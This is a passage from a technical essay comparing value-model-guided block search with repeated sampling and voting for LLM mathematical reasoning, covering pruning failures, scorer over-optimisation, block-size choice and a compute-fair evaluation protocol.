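| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, the ones it is meant to help with. The comparison even favours search, because search sampled eight candidates at every step of each finished response. With the same compute, repeated sampling would have had roughly eight attempts for each one in the table.

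The main cause was that the value model discarded viable candidates early. Yu and colleagues generated rollouts from the candidates at each step to find out which could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the value model had at some point rejected every such candidate.

Extra samples don't fix this, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each selection keeps at least one good path 95% of the time. After 20 selections, only 36% of searches still have a good path. By comparison, if the base model solves the problem in 10% of independent attempts, at least one of five attempts succeeds 41% of the time, and at least one of 32 succeeds 97% of the time. A larger search can exceed the 36% limit only if its extra paths differ enough that the same mistakes don't eliminate them all. With four selections instead of 20, 81% of searches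 would still have a good path, which is another reason to use long blocks.

Discarding candidates early does more harm when the ones kept are too similar. When Yu and colleagues chose candidates almost uniformly at random instead of strictly by rank, the share of selections that kept a good path rose by 6 percentage points on ordinary competition problems and by 11 on levels left out of training. The top-ranked candidates probably resembled one another, so they tended to fail together.

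This need not conflict with the control experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which random choices did worse. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any response is right, but a user usually needs one answer. A more varied set of responses can raise coverage while making it harder to pick the right one by voting. Coverage is the better measure when a program can check every response, as with formal proofs.

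*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the accuracy of single answers from best-of-8 and two versions of beam search. Across 23 sets of problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and the beam searches averaged 71.8% and 71.9%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight independent responses was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the step-level model often failed to recognise a correct solution. The study covers only one base model and one scorer.

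Cinquin and colleagues also found that the scores' correlation with the final result fell from about 0.5 near the end of a solution to 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even exact values would correlate less with the result early on, when it is still undecided, although the researchers treat the drop as a flaw in the scorer. The correlation of about 0.5 near the end is more worrying, because exact scores for finished solutions would have a correlation of 1.

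### Exploiting the scorer's mistakes

The more candidates a search compares, the more the winning score tends to be too high. If several blocks are equally good and the scoring errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, the winning score is too high by an average of 0.06 with two candidates and 0.23 with 64. This may be one reason a width of 2 worked best for Wang and colleagues.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) shows how much the search method matters. With Phi-3.5-mini as the base model and a budget of 64, beam search solved 53.0% of a standard set of 500 problems and best-of-N solved 65.8%. A search that added a penalty to the same step-level scores solved 70.2%. The scores were therefore useful for judging unfinished solutions, but ordinary beam search relied on them too heavily.

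Errors also grow when the value model scores text unlike its training data. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the two step-level models gained only 0.4 points each from search, probably because their training hadn't prepared them for such long reasoning. The same mismatch could also explain why the gains shrank with larger base models.

A different base model isn't always a problem, though. Liu and colleagues trained a value model on responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to guide models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The average reward rose by 11.5, 11.8 and 12.8 points. In a safety test, a value model trained on an uncensored model's responses raised the safety-trained model's share of safe answers from 92.9% to 97.5%, while one trained on the safety-trained model's own responses raised it to 96.1%. Liu and colleagues say the uncensored model's responses were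 more varied, and those responses probably also included more harmful examples to learn from. A mismatch seems to matter less when the models are closely related and the task is to recognise safe or helpful text.

### Choosing a block size

No block size suits every system. Chen and colleagues varied g, the number of steps between checks. Their search keeps B prefixes, extends each by g − 1 steps without checking, and then samples k alternatives for the next step. For solutions of L steps with T tokens each, the cost is approximately

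2 · B · (L/g) · [T · (g − 1 + k) · P_g + α · k · P_v],

where P_g and P_v are the parameter counts of the base model and the scorer, and α depends on how much text the scorer reads per call. With k = 4, checking every step makes the base model write four steps for each step of progress. Checking every third step cuts this to two.

With a strong mathematics model, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy, slightly more than checking every step, while using a quarter of the computation. On the same problems, a weaker general-purpose model did best when every step was checked. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also treats the best frequency as depending on the compute budget, the difficulty of the problem and the scorer's accuracy.

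A developer can choose a size as follows:

1. Set aside problems that won't appear in the final test, with the same difficulty and response length as the expected traffic.
2. From a few hundred prefixes, sample pairs of blocks at several lengths, such as 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. For an agent, use whole steps.
3. Generate rollouts from both blocks in each pair and count how often the one with the higher score also succeeds more often. Rule out lengths at which the value model is close to chance.
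4. Run the complete search at the remaining lengths, and also with one block as long as the whole response, which makes the search equivalent to sampling finished responses.
5. Choose the length with the best accuracy at the intended compute budget. Repeat the test after any change of base model, value model or budget.

### A comparison that counts the value model

Wang and colleagues report that search matches plain voting with much less computation, and they put the value model's computation at 0.024% of the base model's. That estimate counts only one token for each of the four calls per response, but the value model has to read the whole block before it can score the last token. Reading 16,384 tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 49 trillion operations, the same as generating them with a base model of that size. The true overhead is therefore close to 100%, so search has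 to match voting with less than half the samples to reduce total computation.

The total cost is roughly

2 · (tokens written · P_g + tokens scored · P_v),

including all discarded blocks. This leaves out the extra attention cost of long contexts. It also assumes that the value model stores its work on earlier blocks. If it rereads the whole prefix each time, four blocks require 2.5 times as much reading.

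| Base model | Value or reward model | Cost relative to the base model alone | Plain votes for the price of N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 128 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.2 | 78 |
| 14 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.1 | 71 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 5.7 | 363 |

Weighted voting also has to run the value model on every response, so it uses about as much compute as search at the same N. This makes search's 2.5-point gain over weighted voting a fairer measure than its 6.0-point gain over plain voting, which doesn't use the value model.

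A fair test of block search would include these steps:

1. Give plain voting as many extra samples as the value model's computation would pay for.
2. Run weighted voting and best-of-N with the same value model, so that any further gain comes from the search itself.
3. Run the search with randomly chosen blocks and the same final vote, to check that the intermediate values help.
4. Test at least four budgets, up to the largest that anyone would use, because search can lead at small budgets and lose at large ones.
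5. Report both the accuracy of the chosen answer and the coverage.
6. Measure the elapsed time. Independent responses can run without waiting for each other, while search has to wait for the slowest block in every round. Neither method can stream its answer if a vote at the end decides it.
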